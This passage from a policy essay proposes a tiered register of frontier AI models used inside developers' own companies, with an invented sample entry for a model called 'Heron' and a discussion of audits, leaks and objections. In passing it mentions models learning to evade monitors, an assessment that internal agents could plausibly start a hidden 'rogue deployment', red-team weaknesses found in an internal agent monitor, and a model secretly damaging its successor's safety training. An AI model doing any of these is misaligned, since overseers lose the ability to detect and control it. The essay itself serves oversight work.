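*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information with different groups depending on its subject. Only governments would learn about training runs and current or planned uses. Independent experts, and other developers that also contribute reports, would see information on risks, accidents and safeguards. If one company discovered that its model had learned to evade a common type of monitor, its competitors could quickly hear about it and check their own models, without learning how the company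 had trained its model.

Delaney and colleagues recommend keeping evidence about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a description of how a company screens and watches its staff would help a disloyal employee. They also point out that a misbehaving AI system might get access to a published description of its safeguards, a problem that designers of public registers never had to consider.

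The confidential tier should therefore contain more than the public one, unlike the EU's non-public entries. The public could still see how many models each company was using internally. The register could publish the models' names and dates after a delay, so that competitors would not learn about a new model months before its release.

### A sample entry

Larkfield is an invented developer, and Heron is its newest model. The entry below describes Heron two weeks after staff began to use it.

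| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield | Public |
| Identifier | LF-2027-004 | Public after 90 days |
| Status | In internal use | Public after 90 days |
| First use | 1 March 2027 | Public after 90 days |
| General purpose | Programming and AI research | Public after 90 days |
| Version | First staff version, usual safeguards | Confidential |
| Relation to released models | Larger successor to Larkfield's public model | Confidential |
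| Users | 40 researchers | Confidential |
| Systems it can reach | Research code; no control of training runs | Confidential |
| Longest run without human steering | Eight hours | Confidential |
| Changes to the training process that an expert reviews | All | Confidential |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of every action | Summary public after 90 days |
| Risk report | Received 15 March 2027 | Confidential |
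| Last checked | 15 March 2027 | Public after 90 days |

Larkfield must log each change within three days. If the change affects the safety case, the company must also revise its risk report within 14 days. The public count of Larkfield's internal models rises by one as soon as the company files.

| Date | What happens | What Larkfield files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 40 researchers start using Heron | Short entry by 4 March, risk report by 15 March |
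| 12 April | Larkfield trains Heron further on the company's own code | New version line by 15 April, revised report by 26 April |
| 3 May | 2,000 staff get access, and Heron may start training runs | New access lines by 6 May, revised report by 17 May |
| 30 May | The 90 days end | Nothing; the delayed fields become public |
| 20 June | A successor replaces Heron, which Larkfield never releases | Retirement date and successor by 23 June |

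The April upgrade may matter more than it seems to, because Kwon and Casper note that training a model on its developer's code can make it much better at navigating internal systems. The register keeps the line for the old version so officials can see which version did which work.

The change in May matters more, although Heron itself stays the same. A register based on size, training compute and data would not require a new submission. Quarterly snapshots would miss the change too. The 31 March snapshot would show 40 users and no control of training runs, and by 30 June Heron would be out of use. For almost seven weeks between those dates, 2,000 people could use a model that could start training its successors.

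A retired model still poses some risk, because someone could steal or run the stored copy. Delaney and colleagues would ask who retains access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Larkfield would keep that confidential field up to date, and the public entry would stay online with the status "retired".

### Checking entries without publishing secrets

Outside assessors can inspect internal models and publish only their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents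 run without human knowledge.

METR also stated that, except where its report said otherwise, the companies had not removed anything else important to its conclusions. A statement like this lets readers learn whether the withheld information would have changed the result, even though they can't see it. An auditor of a register could make the same kind of statement about each company's entries.

An assessor can still miss a model that the company doesn't mention, and an assessment covers only a limited period. METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview in its second week, so an assessment a month earlier would have missed the model.

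Testing can also reveal weaknesses that a paper audit would not. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A truthful entry under "safeguards" would not have revealed them if Anthropic didn't know about them.

Public registers have always lacked an independent list to compare with their entries. For internal deployments, the company's computing records could provide one. An auditor might pick a random week, find every large model that ran on the company's machines, and look each one up in the register. If 12 were running and nine had entries, coverage that week would be 75%.

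In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to see such records but acknowledge that accounting for computing power is technically difficult. They expect auditors to take many of the company's figures on trust in less thorough audits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for a company to prove that a cluster ran only the work it declared, but the method does not help find a cluster the company never declared.

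Access logs would add the dates people used each model and how many people used it, which is enough to check several fields in Heron's entry. They would not reliably show what people used the models for. A company could also edit its logs, so auditors would need to compare them with other records.

Employees may be the only people who notice a false entry, which is why Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protections essential. But many employees would not know what the register contained about the model they used. Companies could display each model's identifier in the staff tool and let employees read the basic fields. An engineer would then know something was wrong if the identifier was missing, or if the tool showed "no control of training runs" for a model that was starting one. This would not help with a secret project whose few members all wanted to hide it.

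**Release documents** offer an easy way to check the register after a model's release. An official could compare the register with a date like the one in the Mythos Preview system card. This check comes too late to affect internal use, and it is impossible for a model like Heron that the company never releases. The company also writes both documents, so it could repeat the same mistake in each.

### Objections to a register

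**Leaks and theft.** A register would give spies one place to look for information about the world's most valuable models. McKernon and colleagues say that details such as the locations of computing hardware and the names of people with access could help an attacker. The register can omit both. Under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, developers would not hand over the models or their training data. Officials could read the full risk reports at the company's offices and store only the log.

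That would reduce the damage from a leak without removing the risk. A thief could learn even from Heron's short entry which model to steal and how many people had access to it. A government that can't protect the register shouldn't collect the information in the confidential tier. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a recipient needs, ahead of technical competence, the capacity to respond, and independence.

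**Cost.** Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to work out which models its staff are using. A company that can't easily list them has a problem worth paying to fix. After that, the log should be cheap to maintain. The risk reports will cost more, although developers already run many of the tests for their own purposes, and Delaney and colleagues would let them reuse recent results. Small companies would have a stronger case for an exemption.

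**Relabelling.** Companies may still argue that the law doesn't cover their internal work. They already have some reason for caution in Europe, where the AI Act may cover models they never release, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The register's two triggers would leave less room for this argument but would not rule it out. A company could use a powerful model sparingly for one very sensitive task and deny that it relied on the result. Officials would need the power to decide such cases themselves.

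**A register could give false reassurance.** People may assume that a registered model is safe. The risk is greater if companies write all the entries and nobody checks them. Delaney and colleagues would require each risk report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. Those are good rules for register entries too.

They also recommend accepting a safety case that shows an internal model adds little risk compared with AI that is already public. This could make the problem worse, because each dangerous public release makes the next internal model easier to justify. A report should give the total risk as well as the added risk.

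**Developers abroad.** A national register would not show what companies in other countries do with their internal models. Making it illegal to use an unregistered model, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, would put pressure on a foreign company that wanted customers in the country, but not on one that used its best model only in its own country. McKernon and colleagues hope that governments will recognise each other's registrations, though this would mostly help among allies.

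Publishing too much could also speed up the AI race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company reveals a large shift of computing power to internal research, its competitors may make a similar shift. This is a good reason not to publish such figures, but a weak reason to withhold them from the government, because officials who know what domestic companies are doing at least understand part of the race better.

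### Where the comparison with public registers fails

More than 500 organisations have joined the Dutch register, and many of their systems hardly change from one year to the next. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so they would be easier to find, and someone could read every entry in full. But a company's list of models may be out of date within weeks. A short deadline and regular inspections would therefore help more than the reminders to register that helped to fill the public registers.

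People at risk from internal deployments are also less likely to know that something has gone wrong. A Dutch motorist who gets a parking fine knows about it and can ask how it was decided. If an internal model damages its successor's safety training without being detected, people who later use the successor have no reason to suspect it and no decision letter to show a lawyer.
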